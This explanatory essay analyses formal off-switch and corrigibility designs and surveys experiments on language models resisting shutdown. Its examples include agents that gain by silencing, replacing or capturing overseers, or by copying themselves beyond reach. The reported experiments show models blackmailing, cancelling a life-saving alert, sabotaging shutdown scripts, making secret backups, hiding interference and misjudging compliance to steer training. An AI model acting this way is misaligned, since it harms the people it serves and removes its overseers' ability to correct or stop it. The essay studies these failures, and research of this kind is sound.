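Nayebi counts an off-switch as working if the agent would shut down after waiting and receiving an OFF reply from the human. This definition doesn't require that anyone be able to reply. If the fumes in option B leave the supervisor unconscious, the radio and the switch still work, so the robot's score for switch access stays at 0.

The low-impact goal may register the loss. One auxiliary measure that Nayebi proposes is the highest probability that something other than the agent could switch it off within one step. If only the supervisor could do so, the fumes reduce this measure from 1 to 0. Suppose the robot asks for permission to use the faster process and doesn't mention the fumes, and the supervisor approves. With the finished job scaled so that option B is worth 1 and the ordinary process 0.98, the scores are:

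| Approved action | Deference | Switch access | Truthfulness | Low impact | Task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.98 | 16.98 |
| Faster process, if the measures register the loss | 10 | 0 | 6 | −2.5 | 1 | 14.50 |
| Faster process, if they don't | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 17.00 |

Losing the supervisor wouldn't change the measure if a colleague, or even another machine, could still press the switch, or if the supervisor had been unable to reach it from the start. In both cases the robot releases the fumes for its direct task gain of 0.02. Nayebi notes that his proofs don't depend on a particular choice of auxiliary measures. This is because they show only that the agent minimizes whatever impact penalty the designers have chosen, not that the penalty reflects a person's death.

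#### "Don't kill all the humans"

One reader asked Nayebi to add "don't kill all the humans" to the set of goals, since dead people can't correct anything. The reader wondered whether it belonged under deference or switch access, or needed a sixth goal, and thought low impact was too far down the list. Nayebi replied that designers could include human survival under switch access, but low impact was enough, because killing everyone would remove so many ways to intervene or recover that the agent would never find it worthwhile.

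His answer is convincing if the auxiliary measures cover those possibilities. A measure of human survival would do so explicitly, but its effect would depend on the number of other measures, because the low-impact score is an average. With 100 measures, a change in one counts for only a hundredth of the goal's weight, so α₄ would have to be more than 200 times the largest possible task reward.

The reader's concern about the order of the goals is also partly justified. In an emergency that left the robot only two options, killing the supervisor or destroying the switch, the illustrative weights would make it kill the supervisor, because it would lose at most 5 points under low impact for that and at least 7 for destroying the switch. The exchange was also about killing everyone, which would leave nobody to press any switch. When only one supervisor is in danger, other people may still be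 able to intervene, and the robot's measures may hardly change.

#### Repairs

The design discourages the robot from repairing a broken radio link. The repair would raise the switch's probability of working from 0 to 1, and the robot would lose 7 points because the switch-access goal penalizes increases as well as decreases. Nayebi explains that he wanted the agent to preserve access to the switch, not maximize it. The robot also does not have to report the fault, because it satisfies the truthfulness goal by saying nothing.

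### A replaced or misled overseer

If a missing reply counts as a refusal, the robot can't do its job without a supervisor, so it loses everything if it silences its only one. This protection is strong and would have saved the operator in Hamilton's story. In Nayebi's game the human always replies, so designers would have to add the rule. But the rule also makes the supervisor's approval valuable to the robot, so it gains by finding a supervisor who approves more often.

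Suppose the robot asks the supervisor to approve a new shift roster that assigns the console to a trainee who approves every request. The robot has waited for permission and told no lies, the switch works, and anyone can change the roster back. The ordinary job is worth 0.7 × 0.98 = 0.69 to the robot under the old supervisor, who refuses 30 per cent of requests, and 0.98 under the trainee. The difference is the original 30-point gain from lost oversight, on the new scale. None of the higher goals prevents this unless an auxiliary measure covers who is at the console.

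*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what overseers need besides a working control, including authority, relevant expertise, willingness to act and a correct understanding of the situation. The trainee may have the authority but lacks some of the rest. Nayebi shows that corrigibility doesn't guarantee a good outcome with an example in which the overseer always approves. The agent's action is worth −2 to the human and a shutdown −1. The agent asks for permission, gets it and takes the worse option, while meeting every requirement of the one-round theorem. Nayebi's separate proof that people benefit assumes a vigilant overseer.

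The robot might also keep the original supervisor and select what to tell them. Once it has satisfied the four safety goals, it picks the true, low-impact message with the highest expected task reward, given the supervisor's likely response. Suppose the supervisor would approve a job half the time after hearing a full account of its risks, and 95 per cent of the time after hearing an equally true account that mentions only its speed. If the robot gets more task reward when the job is approved, it gives the second account.

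Nayebi answers that the low-impact goal blocks true but misleading statements that would lead to irreversible results. That could stop the robot from hiding a danger of permanent injury, if the goal's measures cover the injury. It wouldn't stop the robot from talking the supervisor into a long series of jobs with reversible effects. Persuading the human does no harm in Nayebi's game because the agent and the human want the same result from the task. But the supervisor has an off-switch because U_N may be wrong, and a robot with a flawed U_N would be just as persuasive about jobs the supervisor should refuse.

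## Valuing everyone's power or welfare when the overseers are few

A penalty for losing an overseer protects only what its designers thought to measure. Nayebi's switch-access goal, for example, protects a switch but not the person beside it. Designers could instead give the agent a goal that covers everybody, such as people's power to get what they want, or their total welfare. Silencing a supervisor would then count as a loss to one of the people the agent serves. How much that loss counts depends on how the goal combines each person's power or welfare, and overseers are usually a tiny fraction of the people included.

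### Measuring a person's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a robot whose only aim is to keep people able to reach a wide range of goals. The robot has no task of its own and doesn't try to work out what any particular person wants. In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived most of the formulas from explicit axioms. The calculation has four steps:

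1. Goal capability, C: for each goal a person might have, the robot estimates the probability that they would reach it, counting later success for less.
2. Individual power, I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, where the sum covers all the person's possible goals. The unit is the bit. Someone who can reach any one of eight outcomes for certain has 3 bits.
3. Present aggregate power, P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where the sum covers all people. A person with little power adds a large term to the sum, and a powerful person adds almost nothing.
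4. Long-term power, L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηP))^ρ], where the sum covers all future steps, γ discounts later ones, and E is the average over possible futures.

The parameters express value judgements. Setting ζ above 1 favours reliable options. At the suggested value of 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes is worth 0 bits, because the quantity inside the logarithm is 4 × (½)² = 1. A higher ξ gives more protection to the people with the least power, η does the same for the periods when people have the least, and ρ makes the robot avoid uncertainty.

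The robot chooses its actions at random, with higher-L actions more likely. This is because the measure will miss some aspects of power, and a robot that always took the action with the highest L might exploit the gaps.

### What the power objective implies for an off switch

Heitzig and Potham proved that their axioms lead to these ways of combining goals, people, periods and possible futures, though they chose the formula for C partly for simplicity. They also analysed a few toy situations. In one, a person gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time, and the robot asks for confirmation once before it obeys.

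Their statements about harm are expectations, offered "without formal analysis". They expect the robot to give people the means to harm themselves only if it thinks they probably won't, and to be even more reluctant where others could get hurt. They also expect it might mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them reach more goals. The only learning experiment, in the 2025 paper, had one robot and one human in a small grid world, with no overseer and no switch. In all five runs, the robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the human's way.

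The formal result on shutdown concerns one person with a pause button and a destroy button. The robot's help adds to the person's power, and a working button adds 1 bit because the person can choose whether to press it. In most cases the robot keeps the pause button working and disables the destroy button, since destruction would end its help for good. In a numerical example, the person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without. The robot leaves the pause button enabled only if it expects the person to pause it in fewer than about one step in eleven.

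That limit is probably too high. The proof uses a power of the number of bits as each step's value, but the objective is exponential in bits. With the objective's formula and ξ, η and ρ all set to 1, the limit in the same example is about one step in a thousand.

The example also gives the button and all the help to the same person. Suppose instead that the robot's help is worth 1 bit to each of 10 million people, and a single overseer holds the pause button. A pause takes 1 bit from everyone, while the button gives 1 bit to the overseer alone. By the same formula, the robot keeps the button only if it expects the overseer to pause it in fewer than about one step in 20 million. A robot that values everyone's power can therefore still gain from lost oversight, and the gain grows with the number of people who depend on it.

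### Clark's account of what escaping oversight is worth

Clark compares any attempt to escape oversight with simply accepting it. The net gain from the attempt is

R = qΔ − c − p(d′ − d)

where

- q is the probability that the attempt succeeds;
- Δ is how much of the expected loss from oversight the agent recovers if it does;
- c is the cost of making the attempt;
- p is the probability that the attempt provokes an intervention that would not otherwise have happened;
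- d′ is the expected loss if it provokes one;
- d is the expected loss from ordinary oversight, which is 30 for the factory robot.

If the robot's option M is sure to work, R = 30 − 1 = 29, as before. If it fails one time in five and failure always leads to a shutdown, R = 0.8 × 30 − 1 − 0.2 × (100 − 30) = 9.

An agent could also make itself indispensable, or influence its overseers to intervene less. Clark doesn't predict which option an agent would choose, but notes that employees and government contractors weigh the same options. They almost never attack the people they answer to, though they often lobby them or make themselves hard to replace.

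Removing humanity would also cut off the electricity, hardware, repairs and money that people supply to the agent. If S is the value the agent would lose without these inputs, success recovers only Δ = d − S. Suppose the factory robot could finish only 60 points' worth of work in a world without people. S is then 40 and Δ is −10, so removing humanity would leave the robot worse off even if it took no resources and was certain to succeed. This deterrent weakens as agents learn to supply themselves.

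It does little to protect a small group of overseers. The supervisor doesn't generate the factory's electricity, so the robot loses almost no inputs by locking the supervisor out, and Δ is close to 30 again. The remaining deterrents are the chance that the attempt fails and the response if it does, and Clark points out that even the harshest response won't deter an agent that is sure of success. An agent might also escape oversight without hurting anyone by copying itself to computers that its overseers don't control, where later punishment could not reach it.

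### How a sum over everyone dilutes harm to a few

An agent whose goal really is human welfare can't achieve it by removing humanity. Clark argues that it can still gain by capturing its overseers, which means manipulating them or degrading their information so that they keep the switch but don't use it. Overseers sometimes intervene for reasons such as legal liability or political pressure, so even an agent with a good goal may expect to lose something from oversight.

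Let X* be the most the agent could achieve if nobody intervened, which Clark equates with the population's total welfare. Let ρ be the overseers' share of the population, and μ the share of an overseer's own welfare that capture destroys. The goal then charges the agent μρX* for capturing all of them. If N is the agent's net gain from capture before this charge, as a fraction of X*, the charge deters capture only when

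N ≤ μρ

Overseers can't lose more than their whole welfare to capture, so μ is at most 1. The goal can therefore deter capture only if ρ, the overseers' share of the population, is at least N, the share of the goal that capture recovers.

Suppose there are 10 overseers among 10 million people, so that ρ is one millionth. If capture recovers an expected loss of 0.3 without causing the agent any other loss, the gain is 300,000 times the largest possible charge. The largest charge would equal the gain only if 3 million people held the veto. The charge for killing the ten overseers would also be at most one millionth, so the agent's main reason not to kill them would be the risk of failing.

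These figures are not Clark's. Clark gives example ratios, such as 20,000 people in laboratories and regulators among 8.1 billion, or about 2.5 in a million. But the paper gives no value for N, because every quantity needed to calculate it would be an assumption.

For a welfare goal, 0.3 is also an extreme value. When people stop an agent, they keep the welfare they would have had without it, so stopping it loses only the welfare it was adding. An agent that accounts for 1 per cent of total welfare and faces a 0.3 chance of being stopped can recover at most 0.003, which is still 3,000 times the charge.

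Dilution also affects the direct task gain. Suppose a faster process kills the ten overseers but makes everyone else better off by slightly more than a millionth. The total goes up, so the agent prefers the process even if the overseers would never have intervened. Clark connects this result to the long-standing objection in moral philosophy that adding up welfare ignores the separateness of persons.

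The result holds only under certain conditions:

- The goal adds up welfare across people, so that a loss to a few counts in proportion to their numbers.
- Capture reduces only the overseers' own welfare, not that of the people they protect.
- The agent expects no benefit from correction, either as information about its goal or as a check on its mistakes.
- The most the agent can achieve equals the population's total welfare. A goal that counted only improvements would need a different comparison.
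- The agent manipulates only the overseers. If it had to mislead millions of voters to influence them, the charge would grow with the number of people misled.
- Capture is worth attempting at all, after its costs and the risk of detection.

The deterrent also depends on whose welfare or power the agent counts. In Clark's example of a community of 10,000 people, 200 of whom are overseers, ρ is 0.02, and the goal can deter capture that recovers up to 2 per cent. If an agent counts only its users' welfare and none of the overseers are users, it loses nothing by capturing them.

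### Other ways of counting people

Clark accepts that a goal giving extra weight to the worst-off can avoid the dilution. Heitzig and Potham prove that under their formula for P, if everyone starts with 1 bit, gains to k other people can't make up for one person's loss of that bit when k is at most 2^ξ − 1. At ξ = 1, the value they chose in 2025, this guarantee covers gains to only one other person. Covering gains to 10 million others would need a ξ of about 23.

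The amount of power people start with matters as much as ξ. The table is an illustration in which ten overseers among 10 million people fall to 0 bits:

| Everyone's starting power | ξ | Rise in everyone else's power that makes up for the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 | 0.0000014 bits each |
| 10 bits | 1 | 0.0015 bits each |
| 10 bits | 2 | No rise is enough |
| 20 bits | 1 | No rise is enough |

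Each overseer who falls to 0 bits adds 1 to the sum that the robot tries to keep small. When ξ times the number of bits reaches about 20, everyone else adds less than 10 in total, and no improvement in their lives can offset the overseers' loss. Strong inequality aversion can therefore protect overseers from death or complete helplessness, and it does so best in a population that is already powerful.

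This protection depends on keeping the dead in the sum. If the formula dropped them, each death would remove a term and raise aggregate power. Heitzig and Potham expect population-ethics questions to arise at large scale but don't settle them.

Inequality aversion also does almost nothing against capture. Suppose the overseers have 11 bits of power because they hold the switch, and everyone else has 10. If the robot locks the overseers out, they fall to 10 bits, and the sum rises by less than a millionth whatever the value of ξ. The formula gives the least weight to the most powerful people, which makes sense for sharing out resources but not for protecting people whose extra power is a safeguard for the rest.

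A strict rule that the agent may never capture an overseer avoids weighing the overseers' losses against everyone else's gains. The rule has to protect each overseer separately. Heitzig and Potham mention a constraint that would forbid actions expected to reduce long-term aggregate power, but an action that took power from ten overseers could still satisfy it by slightly increasing everyone else's. Designers would also have to define capture, which brings back the gaps in named penalties. And the rule wouldn't stop an agent from copying itself elsewhere and leaving its overseers alone.

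The remaining option is to count the loss to everyone the overseers protect. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum includes control over one's environment among the capabilities that make up a good life, and Clark points out that all the governed lose some of it when an agent captures their overseers. The penalty then grows with the population, so the ratio ρ drops out. To deter an agent that would recover 0.003, the loss of control must still be worth at least 0.3 per cent of each person's welfare. Clark also expects training to weaken a term like this, because training tends to reward measured welfare, and people may not notice that their overseers have lost control.

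### When correction is worth something to the agent

An agent that expects its overseers to catch real mistakes loses the benefit of those corrections if it captures the overseers. Call this loss F, again as a fraction of X*. Capture then has no net benefit for the agent when N ≤ μρ + F. A corrected mistake can benefit the whole population, so F doesn't shrink when the overseers are few. Clark considers this the sharpest limit on the dilution result.

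The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows where such a benefit can come from. A robot wants to serve a human's preferences but isn't sure what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human approve or stop it. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example of Russell's in which the robot could book an expensive hotel for Alice. The robot thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value to her from −40 to 60. Booking at once is therefore worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, Alice approves 60 per cent of the time, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

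Alice's ability to refuse is therefore worth 8 points to the robot. It would lose those points by silencing her, and it would repair a broken phone line to her if doing so lost it fewer than 8 points. In the factory example, this kind of uncertainty could give a robot a reason to mend the radio link, which the indifference designs and AUP don't do.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is the robot's best choice whenever the human decides rationally and the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. If the robot is certain of the human's preferences, it gains nothing by waiting, and it loses if the human might make a mistake. It also gains nothing if it treats the human's decision as random noise. Their example of an overseer who makes mistakes is a toddler who rides alone to preschool in a self-driving car and should not have an off switch within reach.

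Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants will defer more, but it will also propose worse actions, and the loss grows with the number of actions available.

#### A confident robot and an unreliable answer

Neth shows that when the robot is confident, a small chance of human error is enough to end its deference. Suppose the hotel could be worth anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is now worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If Alice's answer misrepresents her preferences with probability ε, through a bad phone line or a lack of honesty with herself, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. The robot then does better by not asking once ε is above about 1.2 per cent. In the first example, where the robot was less sure, asking remains better until ε reaches about 31 per cent.

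The robot's behaviour is reasonable if its confidence is justified. But the game was meant to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, and Neth points out that they must instead give the robot accurate initial beliefs about those preferences, which may be as hard.

Neth also questions whether every agent would value the information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn something that could mislead it. An agent that isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly may also refuse free information, and exact updating is computationally intractable in general. Neth concludes that proving deference requires assumptions that many real agents may not meet, and that weaker assumptions prove very little. Deferring at a high rate may not be enough if the agent makes an irreversible change to the world when it doesn't defer.

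#### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption and found that an AI may skip asking even a perfectly rational human. In their example, an AI has written code to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code is of the older or the newer type. All four combinations are equally likely:

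| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human approves on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0, and the average result is 1. The AI does better if it runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code. The human then knows that any request concerns newer code and can answer correctly, which raises the average to 1.75.

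Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human more information, or letting the AI send a limited message, can make the AI defer less often. The AI can always defer without loss if the human already has all the AI's relevant information, or if the AI can tell the human everything it has observed.

An AI that sometimes acts without asking its overseer can still benefit from having one. In this example, the AI consults the human about half the time, but without the human it would average only 0.5, a loss of 1.25. The two share the same payoff, so the AI's choice serves them both. The danger arises when that payoff leaves out something people care about, such as a supervisor's safety, and the AI acts without asking in exactly those cases.

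Clark adds that correction is likely to become less valuable as an agent becomes more competent and makes fewer mistakes. A patient agent could also accept corrections while they are useful and capture its overseers afterwards.

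## What language models do when an overseer stands in the way

Indifference and impact penalties both correct a utility function or reward that somebody has written down, but nobody writes a utility function for a language model. Developers first train the model to predict text, then adjust it with example answers and rewards. This produces a very large set of numerical weights that contain no U_N for a designer to find and correct.

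The expected-utility account may still predict what such a model does. If so, the model should resist more when people are more likely to stop it and when it has more to lose, and it should leave its overseers alone when it has nothing to lose. Researchers have looked for this pattern in simulated workplaces.

### The executive in the server room

In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study of "agentic misalignment", meaning that an AI agent acts against the people it works for. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes how the researchers put 16 language models in charge of a fictional company's email, in some versions with a harmless goal such as promoting American industry. From the emails, a model could learn that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per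 cent of runs, according to Fortune (2025), and the lowest rate among five leading models was 79 per cent.

The most extreme scenario resembled the factory robot's option M. The executive was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and an automatic alert would bring the emergency services unless the model cancelled it. PC Gamer reported that the researchers warned the models in the prompt that cancelling the alert could affect the occupant's safety. On average, the models cancelled it in about 60 per cent of runs. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94 per cent, Claude Opus 4 in 65 per cent and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says* adds that most models would cancel the alert when they faced both replacement and a conflict between their goal and the executive's plans.

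Cancelling the alert helped a model only by keeping it in operation, so its entire gain came from the loss of oversight. In theory, indifference would remove that gain. An AUP penalty would also apply, because if the model had done nothing, the executive would have survived and replaced it.

The expected-utility account fits the finding that no model blackmailed anyone in control versions without the threat of replacement. It fits less well with the behaviour of models that learned their replacement would have exactly the same goals. An agent that cared only about those goals would have lost little by giving way, but these models still misbehaved at high rates. Claude Opus 4 wrote that it could not verify the claim about its replacement, which would make its resistance rational, but Salib cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its behaviour.

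Adding rules to the models' instructions reduced the blackmail but didn't prevent it, according to *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which summarizes the study. That finding is about blackmail, so it doesn't show how many models would have let the alert through if instructed not to endanger people.

### Objections to the scenarios

Anthropic called the server-room scenario "extremely contrived", as Fortune reported. The researchers had deliberately closed off milder options, for example with emails showing that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind. Salib accepts that many models would otherwise have tried persuasion first, but replies that real agents will also face situations with few options. Anthropic said it wanted to find out whether models have "red lines", acts so serious that they would not consider them. An artificial story can show that a model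 lacks such a limit, but not how often a deployed model would let someone die.

The models may also have suspected that they were being tested. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where it said it was being tested. If these statements reflect what the model believed, the overall rate understates how often it would resort to blackmail when it believed the situation was real.

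A year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Teaching Claude Why*. They considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour, and concluded that a gap in safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all of that training had been ordinary chat without tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which included science fiction about rogue AI. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name does not affect the chance of a shutdown or what the agent would lose, so it would not change an expected-utility calculation.

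### How newer models do on the old tests

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar scenarios. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well. Claude Opus 4.5, released after Anthropic adopted these methods, showed no misbehaviour on the agentic misalignment tests.

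*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail and espionage scenarios with newer models, which declined to take the harmful actions. But the paper argues that a real test now needs harder and less public scenarios. Anthropic had already decided in October 2025 not to report full results on its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested.

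There is some direct evidence that this awareness matters. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the first author of the 2025 study, reports that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognizing a test, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent. That is still far below the earlier 96 per cent, so most of the improvement seems to be real, but the zero understated the model's tendency to blackmail.

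The problem has grown with newer models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of Anthropic's automated audits, the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether treating a situation as a test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

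### Shutdown requests during ordinary work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) test models without inventing a dramatic scenario. They take a recording of an agent doing an ordinary programming job, cut it off at a random point, add a request to stop, and have a model continue it. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first check the request's digital signature to confirm that it comes from a trusted operator. The six versions of the request range from a plain "stop now" to notice of an emergency elsewhere in the company. Elliott Thornley, who proposed agents that compare only runs of equal length, co-wrote the paper.

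The team tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and on 50 real developer sessions from a collection called SWE-chat. They made each of six requests at ten points in every task and session, for a total of 63,000 tests. They also ran a smaller set of benchmark tests without the signature check. In another 32 runs per model, they hid a fake shutdown request in the data the model was reading. The right response was to carry on with the task.

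| Model | SWE-bench: did not comply, with / without signature check | Terminal-Bench: with / without | SWE-chat: with | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% / 8.7% | 11.7% / 47.5% | 6.1% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% / 16.0% | 8.5% / 6.7% | 1.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% / 11.0% | 3.9% / 29.1% | 1.8% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% / 6.7% | 1.1% / 4.0% | 0% | 26 of 32 |
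| Grok 4.6 | 0% / 0% | 0.4% / 7.3% | 0% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% / 0.3% | 0.3% / 3.7% | 0% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1% / 3.7% | 0% / 23.0% | 0% | 1 of 32 |

An agent that valued only a finished task would ignore the request whenever it could. Unlike the factory robot, these models usually stop. The rates slightly understate how often they fail to stop, because they count only replies that postponed, refused or carried on with the work. On Terminal-Bench, another 6.0 per cent of replies did none of these but didn't stop either.

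Doubt about who sent the request seems to explain part of the resistance. Claude Fable 5 failed to comply in 23 per cent of Terminal-Bench tests without the signature check and in none with it, and it almost never accepted a fake. But doubt doesn't explain all of the resistance, because in 60.8 per cent of the failures on SWE-chat, the model had already confirmed that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of the SWE-chat failures that Biyani and colleagues could classify, the model's stated reason was that the task came first. When a warning about its budget ended with an order to stop, Kimi K3 treated the warning as a reason to hurry and finish.

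The developer sessions also look realistic. AI judges scored their likelihood of being a test at 0.79 on average, close to the 0.81 they gave real deployments. The benchmark versions scored about 0.95 or higher.

The main limitation, which Biyani and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method starts when the request arrives. An agent that had manipulated its operator into never sending a request would score as fully compliant. The method would also miss the factory robot's options M and B for the same reason.

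### When the decision concerns the agent itself

Zhang and colleagues tested models in 142 scenarios with more at stake for the agent. In each, a simulated person asks the agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept deletion, hand its work to a replacement or report its own fault. The agent has tools, so the researchers could check what it did as well as what it wrote. They count an agent as self-preserving if it tries to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, even if it only protests before complying.

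Across 15 models, self-preservation occurred in 26.4 per cent of 6,944 runs, with rates ranging from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70 per cent of the self-preservation cases, the person didn't get the outcome they needed, and in 35 per cent, the agent promised to take the required step and never did.

These experiments come closer to testing the expected-utility account, because the researchers changed one condition at a time. The agent blocked the outcome in 24 per cent of runs when it faced permanent deletion, and in 12 per cent when it faced restriction instead. It cited the task as its reason in about half as many cases when the work was likely to succeed without the agent. The account predicts both results for an agent with less to lose. But changing whether anyone would see the agent's behaviour had no significant effect, although a calculating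 agent would consider the risk of detection.

Agents also don't always preserve themselves for their own sake. Agents asked to uninstall themselves and delete their memory resisted in 10 per cent of runs, and in 54 per cent when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. An overseer might well welcome an objection to deleting those notes.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate here, yet it almost always obeyed the plain requests in ShutdownMod. Lynch and colleagues tested the same model in a simulation where a project leader at an AI company overruled its ethical objection to an experiment and restricted its right to post comments. The model interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Most of the 11 other models intervened openly in some runs, but only Kimi K2.6 hid what it had done, and only in one run. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking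 models by these figures, because they had searched for scenarios that would make particular models fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro also remarked in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. Still, its results in the three studies show that a low score on one kind of test is a poor guide to the score on another.

These experiments don't test indifference or AUP, because developers didn't train any of the models with a compensating term or an AUP penalty. A model that stops when asked may have learned to follow instructions, so its obedience isn't evidence that either design would work. The nearest evidence comes from the small models that Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference about trajectory length.

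### Instructions compared with penalties

Telling a model not to resist shutdown looks like adding a named penalty. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes earlier tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs without such an instruction and in 7 of 100 with one. The same instruction had much less effect on Grok 4, which still interfered about 90 per cent of the time.

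A penalty in a utility function would work differently from an instruction. In the factory example, a penalty for the loss of oversight always blocks option B if it is above 32 and never does if it is smaller. An instruction has no size to compare with the gain. It makes some behaviour more or less likely, and its effect varies from model to model, so a designer can't calculate how strong it has to be and can only measure how often it works.

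A model can also follow an instruction in form only. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro had instructions to comply gracefully with a shutdown, but it first made a public backup of its memory. When the operator asked it to remove the backup, it made a secret one. This resembles the imaginary drone's attack on the communications tower in Hamilton's story, except that the model actually behaved this way in a simulation.

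### Reward as a training signal

Designers could instead build the compensating term or the AUP penalty into the reward they use for training. Turner's early work on AUP treated a reward function as a statement of the agent's goal, which he later called a misconception. He came to see reward as more like a learning rate for each piece of training data, which determines how strongly training reinforces whatever produced the action. The trained model doesn't necessarily pursue reward, or whatever the reward was meant to measure.

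If Turner is right, the theorems about indifference don't automatically apply to trained models. The theorems describe an agent that maximizes the corrected function, and training on that function may not produce such an agent. Suppose the factory robot never gets a chance to incapacitate its supervisor during training. Its corrected reward is 100 on every ordinary run, whether or not it is stopped, but it never tries option M and receives 99 instead. Its behavior when it first gets the chance depends on how its other habits generalize.

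The compensation could still help during training, whether or not the robot ever cares about reward. As with safely interruptible agents, it would keep training from reinforcing behavior that happens to prevent a stop, such as a misleading report. An AUP penalty might teach a general habit of leaving people and switches alone, or only a habit of avoiding the specific changes it penalized in training.

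Some of the loopholes also become less likely. An agent looking for ways to reduce its penalty might build Armstrong's subagent, but a model that never adopted the penalty as part of its goal has no reason to look for them. If it came across such a trick during training, however, the reward would reinforce it.

Later training can also undo what a model learned earlier. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a set of rules that included avoiding harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as maths problems. The earlier training slowed the change, but after 120 training steps the model gave harmful answers about as often as one that had never learned the rules. Before 92 per cent of those answers, it argued that its rules didn't apply. Kutasov and colleagues found that their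 improvements survived further training, but that training rewarded harmlessness. Teaching a model to be indifferent to shutdown, and then rewarding it only for finishing tasks, would be more like the gpt-oss-20b experiment.

Finally, the penalty must be scored during training, and developers increasingly use language models as judges. Lynch and colleagues gave judges transcripts in which an AI had refused on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had followed its operator's instructions. When Claude Mythos Preview was told that a correct answer would help train such refusals out of future models, it answered wrongly 85.6 per cent of the time. When the stated consequence was reversed, it did so 16.7 per cent of the time. A stricter definition of compliance cut the first figure to 6.7 per cent, mainly because the judge then usually declined to answer. The researchers had chosen refusals that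 Claude models tend to approve of, so the rates would probably be lower for most material. But a judge might also have views about a penalty for weakening human oversight.
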